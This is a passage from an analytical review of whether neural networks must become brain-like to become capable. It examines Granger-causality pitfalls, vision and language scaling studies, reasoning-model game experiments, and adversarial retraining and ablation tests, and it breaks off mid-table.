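$$C_t=a+\sum_{i=1}^{k}b_i\,C_{t-i}+e_t$$

Then the researcher adds the past brain scores:

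$$C_t=a'+\sum_{i=1}^{k}b'_i\,C_{t-i}+\sum_{i=1}^{k}c_i\,B_{t-i}+e'_t$$

Adding predictors always reduces the squared error somewhat, so the test asks whether the reduction is larger than chance would usually produce. If RSS₁ and RSS₂ are the sums of squared errors from the two regressions and *n* is the number of checkpoints forecast, the statistic is

$$F=\frac{(\mathrm{RSS}_1-\mathrm{RSS}_2)/k}{\mathrm{RSS}_2/(n-2k-1)}$$

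A large *F* means that brain-likeness "Granger-causes" capability. The researcher then swaps *B* and *C* and repeats the test. The results can be read as causal only if, among other conditions, the researcher has observed every relevant variable, as *Causal discovery for time series with latent confounders* (2022) notes.

Trending curves break the assumptions behind the test. Maekawa and He (2001), in *On spurious Granger causality*, showed that the test often finds causality between two unrelated series when one or both are non-stationary, meaning their statistical behaviour changes over time. Cook (2008), in *Further analysis of spurious causality*, found that this result depended heavily on leaving terms such as a constant or a trend out of the regressions. Including them helps, but a training curve isn't a steady trend plus random noise, since nearly everything in a network changes quickly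 at the start of training and slowly afterwards. *VARX Granger Analysis* (2024) warns that a shared transient at the beginning or end of two signals can look like a common drive and produce a spurious link.

The false lead from the previous example can also produce a positive Granger test. Take a simpler benchmark whose answers have two tokens, and let per-token accuracy after checkpoint *t* be 1 − 0.5<sup>*t*</sup>. The brain score equals that accuracy, and capability is its square:

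| Checkpoint | Brain score | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.563 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.766 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.879 |

With one earlier checkpoint in the forecast, the following equations hold exactly:

$$C_t=0.25+0.25\,C_{t-1}+0.5\,B_{t-1},\qquad B_t=0.5+0.5\,B_{t-1}$$

Adding past brain scores makes an imperfect forecast of capability perfect, whereas adding past capability does not improve the forecast of brain scores. The test would indicate that brain-likeness causes capability and not the reverse, even though brain-likeness has no effect on capability in the example. If the forecast uses two earlier checkpoints, past capability alone predicts capability perfectly and brain scores add nothing, so the result can depend on *k*.

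**Few checkpoints** make the results less reliable. With 11 checkpoints and *k* = 2, the longer regression fits five coefficients to nine points. A positive result at the usual 5 per cent level requires *F* to exceed 6.94, so adding the brain scores must remove about 78 per cent of the squared error left by the shorter regression. With 34 checkpoints, a reduction of about 20 per cent is enough. If most of the ten runs that Shen and colleagues tested were as short as 11 checkpoints, nine positive results would mean either that brain scores forecast remarkably well or that the curves violate the test's assumptions.

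Short series can also produce false positives. One odd checkpoint can decide the result. A researcher who tries three values of *k*, two benchmarks and eight layer depths has run 48 tests, and two or three of them should come out positive by chance. Ten runs may not provide ten independent pieces of evidence either, because all the Pythia models learned from the same text.

Unevenly spaced checkpoints create a further problem because a single coefficient has to cover intervals of different lengths. When checkpoints are spaced by doublings at first and evenly later, "one checkpoint earlier" can mean 4 billion tokens earlier at one point in the series and 20 billion at another.

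**A hidden driver** can mislead the test even when the series is long and has no trend. Suppose some general improvement in the network, *H*, affects the brain score after one checkpoint and benchmark performance after three:

$$B_t=H_{t-1},\qquad C_t=H_{t-3}\quad\Rightarrow\quad C_t=B_{t-2}$$

The brain score now forecasts capability perfectly two checkpoints ahead. If the changes in *H* are unpredictable, capability does not help forecast the brain score, because the brain score's own past already contains more recent information about *H*. Yet freezing the brain score would not change capability. Simulations in *A new Granger causality measure for eliminating the confounding influence of latent common inputs* (2019) confirm the pattern. Hidden inputs that arrived with delays produced a spurious directed link, but simultaneous inputs did not.

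Unequal noise can have a similar effect without any delay. If the brain score and the benchmark both reflect one underlying skill, but the benchmark measures it less precisely, past brain scores will improve forecasts of the benchmark because they contain information about the skill that past benchmark scores lack.

Researchers can partly address some of these faults by testing the changes between checkpoints instead of the levels, using evenly spaced checkpoints, choosing *k* beforehand, and adding training loss as a third series. A placebo test would be more informative. It would pair the brain scores from one run with the capability scores from another run of the same model, started from different random weights. If the mismatched brain scores forecast capability as well as the matched ones do, the original test has detected how these scores usually change during training, and its positive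 result is weak evidence about what happens inside a particular network. Finding a hidden driver takes a different design, such as the one in Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026), *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*, which varies the model, the training and the data separately.

### Hearing and early vision

Brain-likeness also rises early in models of sound, but researchers drew the opposite conclusion from it. In *Better audio representations are more brain-like*, Pepino, Riera and colleagues (2025) followed EnCodecMAE, a model that learns by reconstructing missing stretches of audio. They compared it with two fMRI datasets, of 8 and 20 people, who heard the same 165 two-second everyday sounds. Using RSA, they found that similarity to auditory cortex emerged early in training and increased progressively, faster in the last layers than in the first.

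The average again obscured differences between brain regions. Layers 7 and 8 of the ten-layer model soon became less similar to primary auditory cortex, where the cortex first processes sound, but remained among the layers most similar to the region behind it. Whether those layers became more or less brain-like therefore depends on the region.

Pepino and colleagues describe brain-likeness as a by-product of learning to fill in missing audio. Shen and colleagues took a similar early rise in brain-likeness as a sign that it is a stepping stone. The early rise doesn't establish either interpretation. The audio study also can't show whether brain-likeness or performance came first, because it compared brain scores with performance on listening tasks across finished models rather than across checkpoints.

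In early visual cortex, it is unclear even whether models become more or less brain-like during training. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment Across Biologically Plausible Learning Rules* (Leutenegger, 2026) trained small image classifiers on 8,000 pictures and compared them at eight checkpoints with fMRI responses to 720 photographs of objects. It reported that a single pass through the training data reduced similarity to V1 by 25 to 90 per cent, depending on the learning rule. The loss was largest for backpropagation, the standard method, and smaller for two rules that rely more on local signals.

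Leutenegger withdrew the comparison between learning rules in August, after finding that a software fault had produced the apparent advantage of the local rules. The decline also turned out to depend on image size. The networks had learned from images 32 pixels wide but processed the brain-study photographs at 224 pixels. In *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, Leutenegger (2026) repeated the analysis at both sizes for five networks trained with backpropagation. At 224 pixels, the average score fell from 0.053 to 0.012 after one pass and recovered to only 0.023 by the end. At 32 pixels, the same networks' final scores were almost identical to their starting scores.

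All these scores are very low. Describing each photograph by a single number, its average brightness, gave a score of 0.054 with V1, about the same as the untrained network at 224 pixels. A change of a few hundredths could easily come from how the network and the analysis handle brightness and contrast.

A further analysis in November made the decline look even weaker. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention*, compared the untrained and fully trained networks. Of 28 RSA analyses on the original brain data, 5 favoured the untrained network, 9 favoured the trained one and 14 were inconclusive. With regression, the trained network predicted brain responses better than the untrained one, both on the original data and in all eight participants of the Natural Scenes Dataset.

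The untrained network's advantage appeared when the analysis kept a pattern of voxel responses common to all the images. The dissimilarities between images then mostly reflected how strongly V1 responded to each image, which depends on the image's contrast. Removing that pattern nearly eliminated the advantage in the original data.

After the corrections, the backpropagation results are no longer evidence that a capable classifier doesn't have to keep V1-like representations. A real collapse in similarity to V1 as the networks learned to classify would have been such evidence. Networks trained with backpropagation did resemble an object-selective area called the lateral occipital complex more than untrained networks did, by 0.012 at 32 pixels and 0.011 at 224, and this effect also survived standardising the network's units. That comparison uses only the start and end of training, so it can't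 show whether the resemblance grew before or after the networks learned to recognise objects.

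## Testing necessity across models: capable systems that are less brain-like

Few developers publish the checkpoints needed to study training, but many finished models are available. Researchers can search these for counterexamples to "necessary at the end", which would be models with high capability and low brain scores, in the upper left of the scatter plot.

### What counts as a low brain score

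Nearly every trained model scores above zero, so the reference point is again an untrained network with the same architecture. A capable model that matched the brain no better than its untrained version would be a strong counterexample.

A weaker counterexample is a pair of models in which one is far more capable but has the same brain score as the other or a lower one. The extra capability did not require extra brain-likeness, so the pair refutes the claim that the required brain score keeps rising with capability. Both models may still need some minimum brain score. Nearly all the published evidence is of this kind.

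Searching a large collection of models for the lowest score also makes errors more likely. If 600 models are equally brain-like and each measurement has an error of 0.02, the lowest score will be about 0.06 too low by chance alone. Researchers who find a candidate this way should measure it again on recordings they didn't use in the search.

### Vision models rose to about 70 per cent accuracy, then fell

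The best-known evidence is the decline in brain scores among the most accurate vision models. Linsley and colleagues made three comparisons, the first using Brain-Score, a benchmark to which anyone can submit a model. At the point where brain scores began to decline, the best models explained about half the variance in the responses of monkey IT neurons.

Brain-Score's entries come from pseudonymous contributors whose training methods may vary widely. The team therefore also tested hundreds of models from TIMM, a standard public library, all trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. They measured accuracy on a version of ImageNet that accepts several correct labels per picture and has a human benchmark. 111 models (30 per cent) performed as well as people, and four, all from the EVA family, did better. Yet EVA-02, released in 2023, matched IT only about as well as MobileNetV3, a network from 2019.

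Among the less accurate models in the library, brain scores rose with accuracy and the amount of training data. Among the more accurate models, none of the factors the researchers examined, including parameter count, architecture type and training data, explained the differences in brain scores.

The third comparison was of the parts of a picture that people and networks use to recognise an object. In an online game called ClickMe, people highlighted the regions they considered most useful. The researchers calculated how strongly each pixel influenced each network's decision. A network trained to withstand images altered to fool it matched people best, explaining about half of the variance in maps of the regions people highlighted. More accurate networks matched people much less well, and some relied on backgrounds or even watermarks.

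This suggests how a network could become less brain-like while becoming more accurate. If boats usually appear on water, a network can identify them more accurately by learning about water. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, had found a similar mismatch between networks and IT neurons in monkeys. The neurons responded to faces, other objects and contextual cues associated with faces, whereas the best-matching units of highly accurate networks responded strongly to backgrounds.

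EVA-02 and MobileNetV3 suit the weaker test because recognition improves to a superhuman level from MobileNetV3 to EVA-02, while the match to IT does not improve. But MobileNetV3 is itself a trained classifier, so this comparison doesn't show that EVA-02's match to IT is close to an untrained network's.

The evidence that brain scores fell is weaker than the evidence that they stopped rising. In the 2023 study, the researchers drew the trade-off as a Pareto front, which contains every model that no other model beats on both measures. Such a front always slopes downwards. For example, four models could have accuracies of 60, 70, 80 and 82 per cent and brain scores of 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.49. Accuracy and brain score would rise together across the group, but the front would contain only the last two models and slope downwards. Direct comparisons between models are more informative. ConvNeXt-Tiny,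 with 74.3 per cent accuracy, predicted the neurons' responses as well as a much larger network with 84.9 per cent accuracy.

The 2023 recordings also covered only 95 neurons in two monkeys, in regions identified by their response to faces. Each monkey saw only 14 images, though at many positions. The regression therefore had to be fitted to patches of those few images, which may be harder with some networks' features than with others', regardless of how brain-like the features are.

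The choice of models may have contributed to the fall on Brain-Score. The model at the turning point, VOneGRCNN, is a recurrent network from a family whose first stage simulates V1. If some of the highest scores near 70 per cent belonged to networks built to resemble the brain, the later decline partly reflects a change in the kinds of networks people built. This wouldn't explain the reversal in the TIMM library.

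A network can be highly accurate without becoming less brain-like. Linsley and colleagues trained six networks to recognise objects while relying on the regions that people had highlighted in ClickMe. These networks predicted IT better than any of the 135 standard networks and broke the trade-off between accuracy and IT prediction. The loss of brain-likeness therefore seems to depend on how developers train accurate networks.

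### Larger studies found a plateau

A more controlled study found that brain scores level off without falling. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) trained more than 600 vision models, varying the architecture, size and number of training images. They scored each model against recordings from four visual areas of the monkey brain, including V1 and IT. They also measured behavioural similarity, or how closely a model's pattern of confusions between objects matched that of primates on 240 images.

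The researchers summarised the trends with two curves, in which *C* is training compute in units of 10<sup>13</sup> operations:

$$S_{\text{neural}}=0.48-0.55\,C^{-0.16},\qquad S_{\text{behaviour}}=1-1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

| Training compute (operations) | Neural similarity | Behavioural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 10<sup>19</sup> | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 0.45 | 0.54 |

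The neural curve can never exceed 0.48, and it is most of the way there by the second row. The behavioural curve keeps climbing towards 1, but halving its remaining distance takes about 100,000 times as much compute. It therefore predicts near-perfect behavioural similarity only at far more compute than the researchers used to train any of their models.

Behavioural similarity also closely tracked the models' accuracy. This is compatible with the ClickMe result because the two studies measured different things. A network can confuse the same objects that people confuse while relying on different parts of the picture.

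*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) extended the analysis to eight datasets, ranging from electrode recordings in macaques to fMRI, EEG and magnetic recordings in humans. Brain scores levelled off in all of them. Models from the TIMM library, which the researchers had not used to fit the curves, followed the same trends. More accurate models still had higher average brain scores, and the gains shrank towards the top but did not reverse.

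Part of this work used the same IT recordings as Brain-Score, so the brain data alone can't explain why one group found a fall and the other a plateau. The choice of models probably matters, and averaging may too, because a fall in IT could disappear in an average over many brain areas. The positive overall correlation in the 630-model study is also compatible with a plateau.

A plateau and a fall have different consequences for the hypothesis:

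| Claim | If brain scores level off | If brain scores fall |
|---|---|---|
| A capable model needs some minimum of brain-likeness | Survives | Survives until a capable model drops below the minimum |
| More capability requires more brain-likeness | Refuted, unless the score has reached its own limit | Refuted |
| Capable models keep all the brain-likeness of weaker ones | Survives | Refuted |
| A model had to be brain-like earlier in training | Untested | Untested |

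If brain-likeness scores plateau as models become more capable, the most capable models may have kept everything brain-like about the weaker ones and added abilities that the score doesn't measure. If the scores fall, the most capable models have lost some of that similarity, so the lost part can't be necessary for their present performance.

The exception for a score that has reached its own limit matters because Gokce and colleagues found that brain scores rose steadily as they trained the regression on more pairs of images and brain responses. For four datasets, the fitted curves headed towards a perfect score. The height of a plateau therefore depends partly on how much brain data researchers have collected, and better recordings might separate models that are now tied.

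In 2023, Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths reported a U-shaped relation between vision models' similarity to human judgements and their few-shot learning, the ability to learn a new category from a handful of examples. Models that were very similar or very dissimilar to people did better than those in between, a pattern that a straight-line correlation can miss. The result counts against a general rule that good learners must represent the world as people do. It does not directly refute the stepping-stone hypothesis, because the comparison used people's judgements instead of brain recordings.

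### Language models and who did what to whom

Brain scores also level off with size in language models. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (Oota, Rowtula and colleagues, 2026) compared models of about 1 billion to 14 billion parameters with fMRI recordings of nine people listening to stories. Models with 3 billion parameters matched the brain as well as those with 7 to 14 billion. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 3-billion and 14-billion models had the same average score, and the 1.5-billion model scored 0.07 lower. That drop could mean that capable models need a minimum similarity to the brain, but the smallest models are also worse at most other things.

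Even the closer match between larger models and the brain may come from smoother activity rather than richer content. In its own comparison with fMRI, *The Platonic Brain* (2026) found that larger models' activity varied more smoothly over time, as the brain signal does, and it attributes the closer match to this shared smoothness.

Stories and ordinary sentences are a weak test of sentence structure, because the words alone reveal most of the meaning. For their fMRI study *When word order matters* (2025, revised May 2026), Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki wrote 108 sentences that separate sentence structure from word meaning. One was "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Its counterparts included one with nearly the same words but the roles exchanged, so that the director brings the cameraman to the equipment.

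Thirty people read each sentence up to four times in a powerful scanner. The researchers used RSA to compare the brain's language network with several ways of representing a sentence:

- **Averaged words** ignores word order and takes the mean of the words' meanings.
- **Transformers** covers five models, among them ERNIE 2.0 and an embedding model from OpenAI, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers.
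- **Meaning graph** links the parts of the event in a diagram.
- **Sorted roles** first labels the words by role, such as who acts and what is acted on, then compares sentences role by role.

A separate group of 502 people rated how similar the sentences were in meaning. The table covers the 918 pairs of sentences that share most of their words.

| Source of the similarities | Correlation with the language network | Correlation with people's ratings |
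|---|---|---|
| Averaged words | −0.20 | 0.44 |
| Transformers | −0.05 | 0.64 |
| Meaning graph | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Sorted roles | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4, asked for ratings | – | 0.84 |
| People's ratings | about 0 | – |

The transformers treated sentences with swapped roles as too similar. When the researchers included all 5,778 pairs, most of which share few words, the transformers matched the brain's language network no better than averaged words did. A model could therefore get a high score on an ordinary brain comparison even if it represented sentence structure quite differently from the brain.

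GPT-4's ratings agreed with people's better than any other method's, but nobody knows how brain-like its representations are, because Fodor and colleagues had no access to its internal activity. The transformers that matched the brain poorly were other models, so these results don't make GPT-4 a clear counterexample to necessity. The sorted-roles method, the most brain-like of the four, also used GPT-4 to label the roles, which further complicates the comparison.

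The brain measure is hard to interpret because people's own ratings of meaning had almost no correlation with the language network, so by this test human judgement isn't brain-like either. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the tasks differed too much, since the people in the scanner read one sentence at a time and the raters compared pairs. The study is good evidence that transformers' sentence representations differ from the brain's, but weak evidence that a model can understand who did what to whom without brain-like representations. A model could hold that information in its activity at separate words, and a single list of numbers for the whole sentence might lose it.

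### The best game player was not the most brain-like

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of them with 32 people who had learned simple video games in an fMRI scanner. The games showed coloured squares on a grid, and players had to discover the rules. In one game, they had to push boxes into holes to reach a key and then a door. The models received the same information as text.

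The researchers could compute brain scores for seven of the models. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored highest in every group of brain regions, ahead of the larger DeepSeek models, although it uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time. It was not among the three best players. DeepSeek V3.2 solved the most levels, though the paper reports its share as 65 per cent in the main text and 87 per cent in a supplementary table. The figures for people are 75 and 76 per cent.

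These models are again only the weaker sort of counterexample. All seven predicted brain activity far better than the systems trained from scratch on each game did. The researchers also compared three Qwen models with untrained versions, and the trained models scored 6.4 to 6.9 times higher.

The brain scores also left out the reasoning that makes these models good players. Botos and colleagues recorded each model's activity as it finished reading the state of the game, before it had reasoned or chosen a move. When the models played without reasoning, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 18 per cent of levels, down from 65, and no model solved more than 31 per cent. Cutting the game history to a tenth of its length hardly changed the brain scores, which suggests that the scores reflected the current scene more than anything the model had worked out.

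EfficientZero, a system without any language training, comes closer to the strong counterexample. It learns from its own play instead of from human writing or labels, which is rare among the systems that researchers have compared with brains, and it uses its own model of the game to plan ahead. Its brain scores were about as low as those of a language model with random weights. In visual cortex, its correlation with brain activity was below 0.015, compared with 0.07 to 0.10 for the strongest reasoning models. Yet according to the supplementary table, it solved 80 per cent of levels, slightly more than people did.

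EfficientZero's 80 per cent success rate needs checking before anyone relies on this example. Elsewhere the paper says that EfficientZero rarely got past the first few levels within the 1,600 steps that the reasoning models had. The 80 per cent may therefore count only the levels it reached, or may depend on its much longer training. EfficientZero also had easier warm-up levels and was trained separately for each game, so its capability is narrow. The study has no noise ceiling, because no two people played in the same way. On one level, half of the participants had made a unique sequence of moves within about four steps.

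The brain region to compare a model with may also depend on what the model does. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) reports that models specialised in one kind of thinking better match the brain system for that kind of thinking. *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (2026) compares general models with models fine-tuned to act, using brain recordings of people playing Atari-style games. Fine-tuning changed how the models matched regions involved in action, but the difference did not show up in overall prediction accuracy. A reasoning model with a low average alignment score could therefore still match the regions that people use for the same task.

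Training a model to reason can reduce its similarity to the brain on at least one task. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026) compared models with brain recordings of 170 people thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects. Models that produced more original ideas tended to be more brain-like, at least when the researchers measured similarity before the models began to answer. But a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on another model's written reasoning correlated negatively with the brain activity behind people's more creative ideas. To use this as a counterexample to necessity, researchers would have to show that the reasoning version was also good at the task.

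### Nobody has published brain scores for the strongest systems

No published study appears to report a brain score for GPT-6, Claude or Gemini 4. This is a serious gap because the systems that now prove open mathematical conjectures are the most important ones for testing a claim about advanced capabilities. The strongest models with published scores appear to be openly available ones such as DeepSeek V4-Pro.

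Computing a brain score requires recording a model's internal activity, which outsiders can't do without the model's weights. The companies that built the strongest systems could compute these scores themselves. Cost is an obstacle even for open models. Botos and colleagues left the largest Qwen model out of their brain comparison because they couldn't afford to run it.

Access alone wouldn't settle the matter, because recordings of people listening to stories or looking at photographs reveal little about how anyone proves a theorem. A better test would be to scan mathematicians while they follow a proof or look for its next step, and record the model's activity while it reasons about the same problem. If the strongest systems scored about as high as today's open models on this test, they would again be more capable without being more brain-like. A score near that of an untrained network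 would refute the claim that capable finished models must be brain-like.

### Could capable models have left the stepping stone behind?

Defenders of the hypothesis can reasonably reply that any of these models, including EVA-02, might have developed strongly brain-like representations early in training, used them to learn something better, and then lost them. A model's final score would then not show whether it needed a stepping stone.

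The reply is a prediction about how brain scores change during training. Suppose a brain score of 0.45 counts as brain-like and two superhuman classifiers both finish at 0.40. A classifier that peaked at 0.50 before it became accurate would fit the reply, while one that never rose above 0.40 would refute the strict hypothesis. Their final scores are the same, so researchers need checkpoints saved during the training of models whose accuracy is beyond the point where brain scores stop rising. None of the comparisons of highly accurate vision models above included such checkpoints.

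The available training curves give the reply mixed support. In the Pythia language models, the middle layers became less brain-like after an early peak. But when Gokce and Schrimpf followed several vision models through training, the models' brain-likeness scores converged on similar levels, with no general decline afterwards. These models may not be accurate enough to show the fall, however, so we can't tell from this result what happened inside EVA-02.

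Some convolutional networks also matched the monkey brain fairly well before any training, because of their architecture, while vision transformers started much lower. Unless the threshold for brain-likeness is set above the level at which those convolutional networks started, the reply can never fail for them.

The reply also makes the hypothesis much less useful, because if a model can lose its brain-like representations and keep improving, its capability is not evidence that its current concepts resemble ours.

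## Testing necessity by removal: what is lost when brain-likeness is taken away

A capable model can have brain-like representations without depending on them. To find out whether it depends on them, researchers can make the model less brain-like and measure which abilities it loses. The two main ways to do this can both damage a model for reasons unrelated to brain-likeness.

**Retraining** continues the model's training with a penalty on representations that predict brain recordings. Further training can make a model lose some of its abilities, so researchers need to retrain a second copy in the same way for comparison, using recordings that don't correspond to the text. They also have to confirm that the brain score fell on recordings not used in the retraining.

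**Ablation** silences parts of a model without changing its weights. The researcher ranks units, or larger parts of the network, by how brain-like they are, sets the output of the top-ranked ones to zero and tests the model again. The usual control is to silence the same number of randomly chosen parts, ideally from the same layers, because damage in one layer spreads to all later ones.

The control parts should also be about as active as the brain-like ones. Zeroing a unit whose activity averages 10 disturbs the network far more than zeroing one that averages 0.1, whatever they represent. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) uses two controls in this kind of experiment: random units and the units least active during the task.

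Even a well-controlled ablation may leave a model as brain-like as before if other parts of the network carry the same content, so researchers should measure the model's brain score again after the ablation.

### Training language models to predict the brain badly

In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (March 2026), Gabriele Merlin and Mariya Toneva retrained three small language models, BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, using two sets of fMRI recordings. In one, eight people read a chapter of a Harry Potter novel one word at a time. In the other, six people read 11 stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, a storytelling programme. In each of the six settings (three models by two datasets), the researchers trained separate copies of the model for each participant.

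Each model had two outputs during retraining. One kept predicting words, the model's ordinary task, in the text the participants had read. The other, called the brain-prediction head, used the model's activity to predict a participant's responses in language regions.

The head learned to predict the brain as well as it could, but a *gradient reversal layer* sat between it and the model. This layer flips the sign of the correction signal on its way back into the model. The head therefore keeps looking for information about the brain, while the model changes in whatever direction makes that information harder to find. The combined loss was

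$$\mathcal L=0.1\,\mathcal L_{\text{words}}+10\,\mathcal L_{\text{brain}},\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{brain}}=-\operatorname{mean}_j\left(r_j^2\right)$$

where *r<sub>j</sub>* is the correlation between the predicted and recorded activity of voxel *j*. The square is important. Without it, the model could push the correlations towards −1, and the brain information would still be there with its sign reversed. With it, the model does best when the correlations are zero.

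The control models went through the same procedure, but with the brain images shuffled so that they no longer matched the words they were paired with. This left no real brain information to remove.

Merlin and Toneva accepted a comparison only if the misaligned model had a significantly lower brain score than its control and both models predicted words in held-out text about equally well. For BERT and the Harry Potter data, the comparisons for six of the eight participants met both conditions.

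They then compared the models on more than 200 datasets from Holmes, a benchmark of linguistic knowledge. For each dataset, they trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from the model's activity, such as whether the verb agrees with the subject in "the cucumber were hurled into the air". They ran each probe with six random seeds and counted a win for a model when it scored significantly higher than the other.

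| Setting | Misaligned model against control, all tests | Areas with a significant loss |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, Harry Potter | Worse (p < 0.001) | All five: syntax, semantics, morphology, reasoning, discourse |
| BERT, Moth | Worse (p < 0.01) | Syntax, semantics |
| GPT-2, Harry Potter | Worse, short of significance (p = 0.055) | None |
| GPT-2, Moth | Inconsistent | None |
| Llama, Harry Potter | Worse (p < 0.001) | Syntax, semantics |
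| Llama, Moth | Worse (p < 0.001) | Syntax, morphology |

Across all six settings combined, the misaligned models won significantly less often than the controls. On average they also won less often in each of the five areas, but none of these differences was significant, because the affected areas varied between settings. The inconsistent GPT-2 result is weak counterevidence, because retraining in that setting significantly lowered the brain score for only three participants and so removed little brain-likeness.

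Win counts also don't measure how much a model lost by. A model that scores half a point lower on every dataset can lose as consistently as one that scores 20 points lower, if the probes vary little between seeds.

Merlin and Toneva also ran the experiment in the other direction. They removed the gradient reversal and trained the models to predict brain activity well, a procedure called brain-tuning. The brain-tuned models significantly outperformed the shuffled controls in all six settings. However, the controls had gone through adversarial training and the brain-tuned models had not, so some of the gap may exist because that training harmed the controls.

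The original models are a better reference. Brain-tuned models won significantly more often than the original models in four of the six settings. But the brain-tuned models had also received extra training on the stories, which could have helped by itself. Brain-tuning on shuffled images would have separated the effect of this extra training from that of the brain data.

### Does the model need brain-likeness or linguistic information?

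Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain-likeness is "necessary to maintain linguistic competence". Their results support a weaker claim, because the brain-prediction head can use any linguistic information that brains also carry. Language regions respond differently to different meanings and sentence structures, so the head can use a model's representations of meaning and structure to predict those responses. To make the predictions fail, the model must discard this information or make it harder to extract. It will then do worse on tests of the same information.

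Researchers could produce a similar loss of ability without any brain data by training a model to discard the information that predicts grammatical labels. This would show that the model needed grammatical information, not that it needed to resemble the labels, which would be one way of locating that information. Brain recordings may have played the same role here.

The control trained on shuffled recordings rules out general damage from adversarial training, but not this possibility. No linguistic feature predicts a shuffled recording, so the control model can keep all its linguistic information. The two models therefore still differ in linguistic content as well as brain-likeness.

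A stricter experiment would first subtract from the recordings everything that can be predicted from linguistic labels such as word frequency, grammatical category and meaning. It would then train the model to be worse at predicting what remains. If linguistic performance still fell, the brain data would contain useful information that the labels missed.

Shuffling also destroys the slow drift of the fMRI signal. The misaligned models were trained to hide anything that tracked this drift, such as position in the story, and the control models weren't. Shifting the recording in time, as Jia did with model activity, would keep the drift.

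The word-prediction results even count against necessity. Merlin and Toneva compared only pairs of models that predicted words about equally well, so the misaligned models in those pairs became less brain-like without getting measurably worse at their main task. This doesn't prove that brain-likeness is unnecessary for word prediction, since a small test may miss a real difference. Merlin and Toneva also measured brain scores only at the last layer, and the intermediate layers, where language models often match the brain best, may have stayed brain-like.

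The Holmes results come from probes, which test whether a classifier can extract a property from a model's activity. This is closer to measuring a representation than a capability. The misaligned models may have stored grammatical information in a form that was harder to extract but that they could still use. A test that has them choose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, as BLiMP does, would measure their ability more directly.

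### Silencing units that respond to language

*The LLM Language Network* (2024), an earlier study by AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, combined ablation with a method neuroscientists use to locate the language network in the human brain. The researchers gave ten language models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, then selected the units in each model that most reliably responded more to the sentences than to the made-up words. A model with 32 layers of 4,096 units has 131,072 candidate units, so the top 1 per cent is about 1,300.

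Silencing this 1 per cent lowered the ten models' average accuracy on BLiMP from 83 to 59 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Silencing the same number of random units lowered it only to 81 per cent. Falcon-7B normally completes "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Silencing random units didn't change this, but silencing the language-selective units made it continue with "SomeSReadWhenISearchSome".

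Smaller ablations had very different effects on different models. Silencing 0.125 per cent of Gemma-2B's units reduced its BLiMP accuracy from 81 to 56 per cent. Silencing the same share of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's units lowered its accuracy by only about two points.

These units seem to be both brain-like and indispensable, but the researchers selected them for responding to sentences, without using brain recordings. When they compared the units with recordings from the language network, small sets of language-selective units predicted brain activity better than random sets of the same size. The advantage was significant for sets of up to 0.0625 per cent of units on one dataset and 0.25 per cent on the other.

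At 1 per cent, where ablation did the most damage on average, the two kinds of unit no longer differed significantly in how well they predicted the brain. Yet silencing one set nearly destroyed the models' grammar, while silencing the other hardly affected it. A brain score based on linear predictivity can't explain these different effects. The score may not distinguish between sets this large, because a regression with hundreds of inputs or more can recover much the same information from almost any part of the network.

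The method worked less well for abilities beyond language. AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted two more brain localizers, one for the network people use in demanding tasks and one for the network they use to reason about other people's beliefs. Silencing the units identified by the first localizer selectively impaired mathematics in only three of ten models, and silencing those identified by the second selectively impaired reasoning about beliefs in only four of ten.

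The language ablation can't show whether a model's reasoning depends on the silenced units. People with damage confined to their language regions can often still do arithmetic and work out what others believe, but a language model receives every problem as text. If it can't understand the question, it will fail the test whether or not its reasoning is intact.

### Silencing heads that resemble human brain activity

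*Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka et al., 2026) comes closest to a direct ablation test of brain-likeness. The researchers selected parts of a model by how closely those parts matched brain activity during a task, then removed them while the model did a text version of the same task. They tested 17 models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

The task is to complete a pattern. For example, the answer after "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat" is "risk", because the sequence has the form AAABAAAB. The task used eight such patterns. In the original experiment, people saw seven icons on a screen and chose the eighth from four options while the researchers recorded their EEG and eye movements. The models received words instead of icons, plus three solved examples.

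The researchers averaged the signal from 17 frontal electrodes during the 600 milliseconds after a person's gaze settled on an icon. They then used RSA to compare these signals with each attention head's output just before the answer, across all pairs of patterns. The resulting rank correlation was that attention head's brain score.

They measured a head's causal effect separately. They scrambled the prompt to remove the pattern, replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. For most models they used a faster approximation.

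Another score, the concept score, measured how consistently a head represented the same pattern across English words, German words and symbols, and across two answer formats.

Finally, the team removed heads cumulatively, starting from the top of each ranking, and compared the results with removing the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table gives the largest extra loss for each ranking, averaged over the 17 models.

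| Order of removal | Largest loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
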